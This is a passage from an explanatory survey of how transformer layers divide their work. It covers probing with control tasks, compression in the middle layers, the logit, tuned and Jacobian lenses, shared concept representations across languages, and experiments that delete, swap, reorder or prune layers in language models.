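Suppose dependencies become readable at layer 2 when the span is short and at layer 6 when it is long, while entities become readable at layer 3 when the span is short and at layer 7 when it is long. Dependencies come first at both lengths. But if three-quarters of the dependencies are long and three-quarters of the entities are short, the average layer is 5 for dependencies and 4 for entities, so entities appear to come first.

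Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal with these two tasks. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities within every range of lengths, but long dependencies had a higher one than short entities. By varying the lengths, they could put seven of Tenney's tasks into 196 different orders. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible orders, so BERT does constrain the sequence, though much less than a single ranking suggests.

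In their 2022 paper *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the probing evidence and concluded that it did not establish a pipeline. They also considered token positions and random seeds, and found regularities stronger than the differences between layers. BERT's organisation may well reflect linguistic structure without each level of that structure belonging to particular layers.

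### Probe capacity and control tasks

A good score may also reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the layer represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

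They applied this to ELMo, an older language model, and compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer of their own:

| ELMo layer and probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| First layer, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Second layer, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The more powerful probe is barely more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

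The choice of measure also changes which layer seems to represent parts of speech better. Probes on the first layer are slightly more accurate, but those on the second are clearly more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and a probe that can identify a word can often predict its part of speech. The same bias probably affects the order in which tasks appear across BERT's layers. In Tenney's sentences, the probe already got 89% of the parts of speech right at layer 0, before BERT had used any context. Part-of-speech tagging may therefore come first partly because it needs so little processing by the network.

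*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control tasks used to measure it don't resemble language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so memorising is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

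More recent studies often design the control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help the model when patched into another run. Activations from early positions help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising the position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed their controls. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), small models tracked the parity of a sequence. The real probes were almost perfect and the control probes stayed at 50%, a gap too large for memorisation to plausibly explain.

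### Why middle layers do well

BERT-style probing is used to find where a known linguistic property becomes readable. A more practical question is which layer gives the most useful embedding (a summary of a text) for tasks such as classifying or grouping documents. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared all the layers of several language models on 32 such tasks and found that a middle layer beat the last layer, the usual choice, by 2% to 16% on average.

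They looked for an explanation in prompt entropy, which measures how widely the tokens of one text spread out within a layer:

entropy = −Σ p_i · log p_i

Here p_i is the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along the i-th main direction. The entropy is 2 bits if four directions have 25% each, and 0.24 bits if one has 97% and the other three have 1% each.

In Pythia, which predicts each token from those before it, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that the model discards unimportant detail there and keeps what matters for meaning. Their results for image transformers support a link between this dip and the training objective. In four of the five they tested, classification accuracy rose steadily towards the last layer. The fifth, which predicts the next patch of an image, had both an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers.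 But BERT's middle layers also make better embeddings than its last layer, even though BERT has no pronounced dip, so compression cannot be the whole reason that middle layers do better.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the dip to a surprisingly simple cause. In the middle layers of many language models, the activations of the first token become enormous. Let M be the squared length of that token's activations, R the total for all the other tokens, and c = M/R. They proved that the largest direction's share is at least

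(c + α) / (c + 1)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. Suppose the first token has length 100 and 100 other tokens have length 1. Then c is 10,000/100 = 100, and one direction holds at least 99% of the total even if α is zero. The entropy is therefore very low, however widely the other 100 tokens spread.

This also removes an apparent conflict with Cheng and colleagues, who found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle of language models. They compared the last tokens of many different texts, while prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text and depends heavily on the first token.

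To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed what the first feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token, also disappeared. The first token contributes almost nothing to the output of such heads, so they are effectively inactive.

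From these results they propose three phases. In roughly the first 20% of the layers, attention mixes information between tokens. From there to about 85% of the depth, the representation is compressed and attention sinks limit further mixing. In the remaining layers, the token vectors become more similar in length and attention focuses on particular positions, which refines the prediction of the next token. Vedang Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped layers and arrived at four stages that are partly similar to these phases.

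The phases fit how results varied by task. Classification probes did best at 25% to 75% of the depth, whereas next-token predictions kept improving to the end. This is good evidence that layers at different depths behave differently, but "compression" describes their geometry and doesn't yet identify a sub-task they perform. The Llama experiment also shows only what causes the dip, not that the dip improves embeddings.

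Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found evidence against that last step. They gave models sets of three sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat", "the cat fled from the dog" and "the cat chased the dog". The first two have the same meaning, but the first shares more words with the third. A layer succeeds if it places the first two closest together. They also trained probes to identify each token from its activations, and tested every layer on embedding tasks.

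Token identity was easy to read in the first layers and hardest around the middle. It then became easier to read again, before getting harder near the end. On most of the embedding tasks, performance also dipped or stalled at 40% to 60% of the depth, close to the point of lowest entropy. The best results came later, after entropy had begun to rise, though not always in the last layer. One model had a similar dip in performance even though its entropy stayed roughly constant.

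Both studies find that the last layer is often not the best, but their results differ on whether the most compressed layers are. This may be partly because they tested different models, with Pythia prominent in the earlier study and Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 in the later one. In either case, information about the words returns after the middle layers, so models do not simply replace it with information about meaning as depth increases.

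### Greek word order and changes of format

When a probe's accuracy falls in late layers, the network may have lost the information or begun to represent it differently. Training a new probe for each layer cannot show whether the representation has changed. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) therefore trained probes on some layers and tested them on others.

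The study used Greek because its case endings mark who does what, so word order can change without changing the meaning. In "the teacher that the student likes is leaving", the Greek for "likes" can come after "the student" (the usual, or canonical, order) or before it. The main test used 128 such sentences and a Greek version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. The probes had to identify the word order from only four statistics of each layer's activations: the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis.

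Probes trained on one layer between about 5 and 19 generally worked on the others in that range, so these layers seem to share a format. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on earlier layers, labelling 99.3% of the sentences with unusual word order as canonical. Around layer 22, the probes' weights also changed sign, so statistics that had indicated one word order now indicated the other. Zacharopoulos and colleagues conclude that late layers recode the sentences towards the canonical form.

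The change of sign is evidence for a new format, but the 99.3% figure is less informative than it looks because the same probe also labelled 98.0% of the canonical sentences as canonical. It gave nearly everything the same label, which could happen if the statistics have different typical values in early and late layers. The reversed sign also does not show that the new format is closer to canonical word order. Four statistics are a very coarse summary of a layer, and the researchers acknowledge that only an intervention could establish recoding. Even so, the method looks for changes in format, which ordinary probing misses. These changes matter because a later layer that can use information in one format may be unable to use it in another.

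### Why a readable property may go unused

Even with good controls, a probe tests only whether information is present in a layer's activations. Its weights are trained to predict labels that the network may never have seen, and later layers may use the same activations differently.

Suppose a layer has two units that both indicate whether a word is a noun, and the next layer uses only the first. A probe could use either unit equally well. If it used the second, changing that unit would alter the probe's answer but not the network's output.

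Language models may be a larger-scale example. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions, then used this average as a direction for scoring new answers. It worked best at 56% to 70% of the model's depth, though they tried no earlier layers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the direction picked the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% for the models' own probabilities.

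The activations thus contained information about the right answer that had little influence on the models' choices. Some of this information may concern how correct answers in TruthfulQA are typically worded, since a direction learned from science questions did not transfer to that benchmark. But the probe's success alone does not establish either that the models know the truth or that they are sensitive to wording.

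Tenney and colleagues point out that the order they found has the same limitation. BERT may work out the grammar of a sentence and then use that grammar to decide what a pronoun like "it" refers to. Or it may work out each from the words independently, with the harder problem taking more layers. The probes would give the same order in either case.

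## Reading the network's provisional answer at each depth

The final step of a language model turns the last layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied this step to the activations of earlier layers in GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens. Unlike a linear probe, the logit lens doesn't need labels supplied by researchers, such as parts of speech.

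The final step normalises the activations and multiplies them by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, for the softmax. Seen from layer l, the whole network computes

scores = U · norm(h(l) + Σ f_j(h(j)))

where the sum runs over the layers still to come. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

logit lens(l) = U · norm(h(l))

The provisional answer at each depth is the one the network would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. For example, given the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess completed the word as "autoreceptor", and later layers changed this to "autoregressive". Typically, the first layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, and the middle layers gave something close to the final answer.

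The method works because directions in the residual stream tend to keep their meaning from one layer to the next. A network that rotated its activations at every layer could produce the same outputs, but the lens would show gibberish. The lens also misses information that the network hasn't yet turned into a prediction. In one test, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a sentence. The lens showed "plasma" only in the last few layers, although the network must have kept the word in some other form until then.

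### Why the plain lens misreads early layers

The logit lens assumes that the corrections it leaves out, those made by later layers, average to zero. Suppose the later layers add 3 to the score of "the" whatever the text. The lens then underrates "the" at every earlier layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the lens's average probability for each token with the network's own. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. The outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models it compared differed by only 0.0068 bits.

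The directions also drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, two dimensions take on such large values at layer 4 that they dominate the activations, and the overall pattern of variation changes gradually after that. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the current token.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that, in a language model that receives images, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" until about layer 45, even on patches that showed a cat. Anyone who tested only pictures of dogs would have concluded that the model recognised dogs early.

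The plain lens can sometimes be useful even in the earliest layers. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) used it to compare likely and unlikely sentence completions in three small models, and the likely ones generally scored higher from the first layer. However, ranking a few candidates is much easier than picking one token from the whole vocabulary, and the likely completions may also be more common words.

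### What the learned correction adds

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens adjusts the activations before the final step reads them:

tuned lens(l) = U · norm(A_l · h(l) + b_l)

The list b_l approximates the average of the missing corrections, and the matrix A_l converts the directions used at layer l into those used at the end. Training keeps the network frozen and fits both for each layer so that the lens's prediction matches the network's final prediction as closely as possible. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often each lens picked the correct next token in a 12-layer model. After the first layer, the plain lens was right 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. After the eighth, the figures were 17.0% and 24.6%, and after the last, both were 39.0%.

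Since the tuned lens is trained on the network's own output rather than on correct answers, it should be less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up information the network ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affect the lens's output, erased each one from the activations of Pythia 410M, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18, directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output (a rank correlation of 0.89).

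But the correction can make predictions that the network hasn't made yet. Early activations after the word "Abraham" identify that word, and A_l could learn to turn them into "Lincoln". Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output when a problem has unspoken intermediate steps. The paper proposes a Jacobian lens instead, which replaces A_l with the average effect of a small change at layer l on the final activations at the same and later positions.

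In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic" at early layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the next piece of the sentence. This order suggests that the model computed nine first and used it to get seven, but the readout alone doesn't show that it did. The readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports that the method did not replicate on GPT-2, a much smaller model.

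### A shared middle space in multilingual models

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2, whose training text was almost 90% English, passes through English when it answers in another language. They chose the plain lens because a tuned lens trained to reproduce a Chinese answer would learn to convert any English into Chinese, hiding the effect.

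A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth, "fleur", for the model to translate. The researchers chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so that they could follow the probability of each version from layer to layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the readout went through three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the vocabulary.
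- In layers 41 to 70, the English word "flower" dominated.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

The smaller Llama 2 models showed the same sequence, as did answers in German, French and Russian. The sequence was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. In the Chinese version of that task, the probability of the correct word rose together with that of the English one.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, rather than an English answer that the model later translates. The English word appears, in their view, because it is the nearest token to that concept, since English dominated the training. As evidence, they measured how closely the activations line up with the directions that stand for output tokens. On a scale where a typical token scores 100%, the activations stayed at about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%,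 so the lens does not show most of what the middle layers represent. The blank first phase is harder to interpret, since the plain lens often fails in early layers.

Later experiments support a shared representation of meaning. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), a team led by Clément Dumas that included Wendler used activation patching to change the concept in a translation without changing the output language, and to change the language without changing the concept. Inserting the average of a concept's activations across several languages even improved the translations, which would be surprising if each language represented the concept separately. Working independently, Anthropic researchers reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses largely the same internal features for smallness and for opposites when it finds the opposite of "small"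 in English, French and Chinese. The overlap between languages was greatest in the middle layers.

This is some of the better evidence for stages in a language model, because interventions on two model families agree with the readout. However, Dumas and colleagues found that the activations encode the output language at an earlier layer than the concept, so the evidence doesn't show that choosing the language is a late sub-task. The last layers may only combine the two.

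### Refinement from image networks to language models

The lenses grew out of the idea of iterative refinement. Greff and colleagues proposed this idea for residual image networks, and they expected the features in such networks to become more abstract only between stages.

According to a formula derived by Jastrzębski and colleagues, each layer's correction should point against the loss gradient. They confirmed this main prediction in all four of their networks, where the corrections did so on average at every layer, and most strongly in the later ones. The last layers mainly corrected borderline images, whose label would change if a probability moved by less than ten percentage points. If these layers refine an estimate, repeating one should refine it further. The researchers ran the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding,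 and accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. There were only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five images.

Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 32 layers. At every layer, the correction pointed against the gradient at least 95% of the time, but the cosine between the two directions never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. Since 0.05² is 0.0025, at most 0.25% of a correction's squared length lies along the direction that reduces the loss fastest. That alignment is still far more than chance would produce in a space with millions of dimensions, so the layers do improve the prediction. But it leaves plenty of room in each correction for other information that later layers need.

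*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that fill in masked tokens over several passes. Late layers predict the final text much better than early ones. The paper also measures whether each layer's step points towards the final activations, but this is weak evidence for refinement, because the remaining displacement is the sum of the remaining steps, including the one being measured. If n steps of equal length are left and they are all perpendicular to each other, each still has a cosine of 1/√n with their sum, or 0.5 when n is 4.

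Not every layer brings the answer closer. In *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens's top prediction was correct at some layer for 47% of tokens, but at the final layer for only 39%. So for about 8% of tokens, a correct prediction appeared at an earlier layer but was gone by the final one. Belrose and colleagues also gave models prompts containing examples with wrong labels, following earlier work by Danny Halawi and others. Accuracy peaked well before the last layer and had fallen to chance by the end. The late layers may have been taking the wrong labels into account rather than refining the earlier answer, since such a prompt is most likely to continue with another wrong label.

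### Early guesses and later revisions

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens to follow predictions through GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut off Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded each layer's top guess for the next token. In Pythia, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the guesses after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Roughly 80% of those early guesses changed by the final layer. When the first layer's guess was a rare token, it changed almost every time.

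Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine". They argue that guessing a common word is the best strategy when little context is available. Later layers then replace the guess with a suitable word.

The same pattern would appear if the first layer made no prediction. When activations contain no useful information, the tuned lens does best by reproducing the overall frequencies of tokens, so its top guess is always a common word. The plain lens, which has no training, showed mostly rare tokens in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the plain lens's failures. To check the tuned lens for bias, they trained a version in which "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most frequent early guess. This makes it unlikely that common words dominate only because they appeared more often in the lens's training data, but it doesn't show that the guesses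 come from the network itself. However, "the" makes up only 4% to 5% of the text, so a lens that always guessed it would rarely match the final prediction. About 20% of the early guesses of the most common tokens did match, which suggests that the first layer already contains some information about the context.

The same caution applies to the finding that easy words need fewer layers. In Pythia and Llama3, determiners such as "the" first became the top guess around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. A lens that favours common words will sometimes be right about determiners in early layers simply because those words are common.

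Their results on factual questions are less open to this objection. When Pythia correctly gave a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Once "New York" is in the text, "City" is easy to predict. Belrose and colleagues found a related pattern in Pythia 12B. In 11 sets of multiple-choice questions, the questions whose answers settled at later layers tended to be those the model learned later in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66.

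### Gathering the options and choosing between them

Gupta and colleagues' strongest evidence for separate phases comes from four tasks with fixed sets of answers. These included MMLU, which is an exam with options A to D, and a sentiment task, which involves labeling a sentence positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, they stayed there while their order changed. On MMLU, Pythia's top choice kept switching, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer.

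To test this without a lens, the researchers ran the model on a sentiment question, saved the activations at the position where the answer comes, and inserted them at the same layer in a run on an MMLU question. They recorded only the model's final answer. When they inserted the activations at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, so the later layers had gathered the MMLU options from the rest of the prompt. When they inserted them beyond the middle layers, the model answered the MMLU question with "positive" or "negative". The activations at that depth already fixed the set of possible answers, and the remaining layers no longer replaced it.

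This switch happened at the layer where the tuned lens first showed only valid options at the top, except in Llama3-8B. In that model, the lens placed the switch too late, partly because "neutral", which was not an option, ranked highly on the sentiment task.

These results fit two sub-tasks, but a single estimate that gradually sharpens could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a network with 32 identical layers is answering a multiple-choice question, and common words start with scores 10 points higher than the four answer letters. Every layer adds 1 point to each letter and another 0.1 to the correct one. By layer 11 all four letters have overtaken the common words, but the correct letter is only about three times as likely as each of the others (e^1.1). By layer 32 it is about 25 times as likely (e^3.2). A lens would show the four letters becoming the top candidates first and the correct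 one standing out later, even though every layer does the same thing.

The patching result would follow too. Suppose the layers treat "positive" and "negative" the same way on a sentiment question. If we insert the sentiment activations after layer 10, those words have gained about 10 points and the letters gain 22 in the remaining layers, so the model answers with a letter. If we insert them after layer 20, the sentiment words have gained 20 and the letters can gain only 12, so the model answers with a sentiment word. The answer switches abruptly at layer 16, even though what the layers do hasn't changed.

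Another patching experiment could distinguish the two accounts by copying activations between two exam questions with different correct letters and finding the depth at which the network's answer changes to match the copied question. In the hypothetical network, this would also happen around layer 16, because the evidence for the set of options and for the correct letter builds up together. If gathering and choosing are separate sub-tasks, the choice should transfer only at a later depth than the set of options. Gupta and colleagues' experiment transfers the set but doesn't test the choice separately. The switching between letters in the second half looks more like a decision in progress than steady sharpening, but small random changes in nearly equal scores could also cause it.

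## Deleting, swapping and resetting layers

Probes and lenses leave a network unchanged, so they cannot show whether it needs a particular layer or needs its layers in a particular order. To test that, researchers alter a trained network and measure how much worse it performs. They usually don't retrain it before measuring, because other layers could take over the lost work during retraining.

### What each intervention tests

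Take two neighbouring residual layers, A and B, and let h be the representation that enters A. The representation that leaves B is

h + A(h) + B(h + A(h))

Deleting A reduces this to h + B(h). The network loses A's correction, and B receives a different input. That change in input can also hurt performance, either because B depends on a result that A added to the stream or just because h is unlike anything B received in training. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that A has a sub-task.

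Swapping layers A and B gives h + B(h) + A(h + B(h)). Both corrections are still added, so if neither depends much on the other, the result hardly changes, even if each layer is important. Suppose A adds 3 to a number and B adds 2. Deleting A lowers the result by 3, but swapping A and B doesn't change it. If B instead doubles its input, an input of 1 becomes (1 + 3) × 2 = 8 in the original order and 1 × 2 + 3 = 5 after the swap.

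Two other interventions change a layer's weights. Replacing layer A with a copy of layer B tests whether the two layers do the same job. Resetting A to the random weights it had before training tests whether the network needs what A learned.

### Early results on image networks

Veit and colleagues showed that residual networks survive the loss of a single layer. They also removed many layers at once from a network with 54 residual blocks, which classified CIFAR-10 photographs with an error of about 6%. Deleting ten random blocks raised the error to about 20%, and deleting 20 severely damaged performance. The error also rose gradually as they swapped more random pairs of blocks.

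They explained this with their view of the network as an ensemble of paths. If an experimenter deletes d of n blocks, the share of paths through exactly x blocks that survive is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With ten of the 54 blocks gone, about a third of the 5-block paths survive and a tenth of the 10-block paths, but only one in 2,800 of the 27-block paths. Most paths pass through roughly 27 blocks. However, Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the total. When they trained a network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active at each step, which kept the paths short, its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

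So a very deep residual network may work like a collection of much shallower ones, which makes a long series of sub-tasks less likely but does not rule out a short one. The researchers swapped only blocks whose inputs and outputs had the same size, so the blocks that work on fine detail mostly stayed ahead of those that work on a coarser version of the image. Deleting the blocks that convert one size to the next did the most harm.

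Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset layers instead of deleting them. In a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, returning the first layer to its initial weights ruined performance, but doing the same to any later hidden layer made almost no difference. They called layers that are sensitive to resetting critical and the others ambient.

A network can need an ambient layer even if it does not need the changes that training made to that layer. When the researchers gave any layer of the same network fresh random weights, drawn in the same way as the original ones, accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The later layers had apparently learned to use the output of the initial random weights.

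In VGG networks the critical layers were near the input, while in residual networks they were spread over the depth. Giving ambient residual blocks fresh random weights also did little harm to accuracy, probably because most of the signal bypasses these blocks. Whether a layer was critical also depended on the task. In an 18-layer residual network, many blocks that were ambient on CIFAR-10 were critical on ImageNet, which is harder.

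Resetting one layer at a time can also greatly underestimate what a group of layers contributes. On ImageNet, a 152-layer residual network had an error of 31.7%. Resetting one of the blocks after the first in each stage raised this to only 32.4% on average. But the error was 41.5% for a network trained without any of those blocks, and 35.8% for one trained with all of them frozen at random weights.

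### Four proposed stages in language models

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran similar experiments on language models. They deleted each layer, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. Including other measurements, they studied 16 models from five families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models still gave the same top prediction for 72% to 95% of tokens. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, as we would expect if the layers' corrections depend little on each other.

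The first layer was the main exception. Deleting or swapping it ruined every model's predictions, spreading them over a huge number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in some models, though GPT-2 models mostly withstood it.

From these results and several other kinds of evidence, Lad and colleagues proposed four stages:

- **Detokenization.** The first layers combine nearby tokens, for example to join the pieces of a long word. Attention in these layers falls mostly on the preceding few tokens and becomes less local with depth.
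- **Feature engineering.** Layers up to about the middle build features that depend on context. Probes that judge whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences do best around the middle, while the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the middle onwards, the model turns features into candidate tokens. The logit lens becomes steadily more confident, and "prediction neurons" appear, which are feed-forward units that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens.
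- **Residual sharpening.** The last layers remove unlikely candidates. "Suppression neurons", which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons there, and the feed-forward blocks make larger changes to the stream.

For the last stage, the researchers also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made the predictions more confident. Repeating them at 80% to 90% of the depth also improved scores on some standard tests, which suggests that the extra confidence was often justified.

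The deletion and swap experiments suggest that the first layers are fragile, the middle layers are robust and, in some models, the last layers are fragile too. They do not show where feature engineering ends and prediction ensembling begins, because the layers on both sides of that boundary tolerate changes well. The evidence for that boundary comes from probes, the logit lens and counts of neurons. The logit lens often fails in early layers, so finding no progress towards a prediction there is weak evidence that the model has not begun to predict. The probes for word meaning scored only a little over 60% at best, where guessing gives 50%.

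Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. Several stages can occur in one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Swapping neighbouring layers tests order only over very short distances, and most neighbours belong to the same proposed stage.

### Rearranging the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made much larger changes. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line who pass along one canvas, each adding a few strokes or none. If all the painters understand the canvas in the same way, the picture should survive some changes to the line. The researchers tested this mainly on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They left the first and last few layers alone and altered a growing block in the middle. For Llama 2, the changes had the following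 effects on a set of benchmarks, from most to least harmful:

1. Replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer
2. Skipping the block
3. Giving every layer in the block the same input and averaging their outputs
4. Running the block in reverse order
5. Running it in random order
6. Averaging the outputs as in the third change, then feeding the average back through the same layers twice more

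Skipping the middle layers hurt performance more than reversing their order, so the layers still did useful work when they received input from the wrong neighbours. Replacing them all with copies of the centre layer hurt most, even though the number of layers stayed the same. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a common format but perform different functions.

Repeating one layer gives weaker evidence that layers have different functions than it seems to, because the repetition moved the activations away from those that later layers normally receive. For example, a layer that adds a fixed correction of 3 would add 15 if it ran five times, whether or not its neighbours had similar functions. But the result does count against a simple form of refinement in which every middle layer runs the same procedure and stops changing the estimate once it is good enough.

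The effect of reordering the layers also depended on the task, and was much smaller for common-sense questions than for mathematical word problems. Nearly every change reduced performance most on the word problems, which were also the only tasks on which running the layers in parallel caused an abrupt failure. In one problem about the total cost of three sets of clothes, the altered model set up the right multiplications but then gave 42 × 3 as 142. If one layer has to use the result of another to do arithmetic, running both at once would cause this kind of error.

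Pythia 6.9B was less robust than Llama 2, especially to changes in layer order. Model size seemed to matter less, since skipping the same proportion of layers had similar effects in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared replacing layers with swapping them in more recent models, measuring how much each changed the next-token probabilities. Swapping never changed them more than replacement did. In Pythia models, the gap grew during training, which suggests that the layers became less able to stand in for each other but not equally dependent on their order.

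The choice of test can affect which layers seem unnecessary. When Garcia used each test to choose layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, the swap test's choices did several times less damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tests worked equally well. Similar activations were also an unreliable guide. Deleting the layer chosen by a standard measure of similarity raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 9.6%, compared with 2.5% for the layer chosen by the swap test.

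### Pruning deep layers and the loss of arithmetic

Deleting layers permanently makes a model cheaper to run, so much of the evidence comes from research on compression, or pruning. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for runs of layers that barely change the direction of the activations. For a run of n layers that starts at layer l, they calculated the distance

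d = (1/π) · arccos(cosine between h(l) and h(l+n))

at the last token of each text. The distance is 0 if the direction stays the same and 0.5 if the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. They deleted the run with the smallest distance and then "healed" the model with a small amount of further training.

The runs of layers with the smallest distances were mostly deep in the network but did not include the last layer. On the MMLU exam, performance stayed nearly flat as the researchers deleted more layers, then fell suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had deleted about half of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. Healing helped only slightly on this exam, so the shortened models could answer most of the questions without it.

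The deleted layers did contribute to the models' performance. Predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse with each deletion, even after healing, and performance on mathematical word problems suffered from any amount of pruning. Layers can also compute something important even when the distance d is small. If a run of layers adds a perpendicular correction one tenth as long as the existing activations, the activations turn by only 6 degrees and d is about 0.03, but the correction could still contain the product of two numbers that the model needs.

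Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge and deeper ones matter for reasoning. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) examined the damage to reasoning more closely in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and trained the rest on answers from the original model. The pruned model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but at most 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution.

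Small errors that build up over a long answer could explain part of this difference. If deleting a layer changes 5% of a model's predictions at random, the chance that a 100-token answer stays exactly the same is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. A multiple-choice question requires only one choice, so errors can't build up.

But Shrestha and colleagues showed that this cannot be the whole explanation. They deleted one layer at a time and asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", scoring only the first token of the answer. Deleting certain layers near the middle of Llama greatly reduced accuracy, even though the model did not have to write a long solution. In Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic depended more on deeper layers, and deleting layer 23 made the model much worse at closing parentheses in code. Summaries of news articles mostly stayed good.

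In Qwen and Llama, deletions around the layers that mattered most for mathematics and code left the text mostly coherent. Mistral without layer 24, by contrast, still solved problems but rambled on after giving the answer. Different deletions therefore impaired different abilities, which is hard to explain if all the layers make interchangeable contributions to one estimate.

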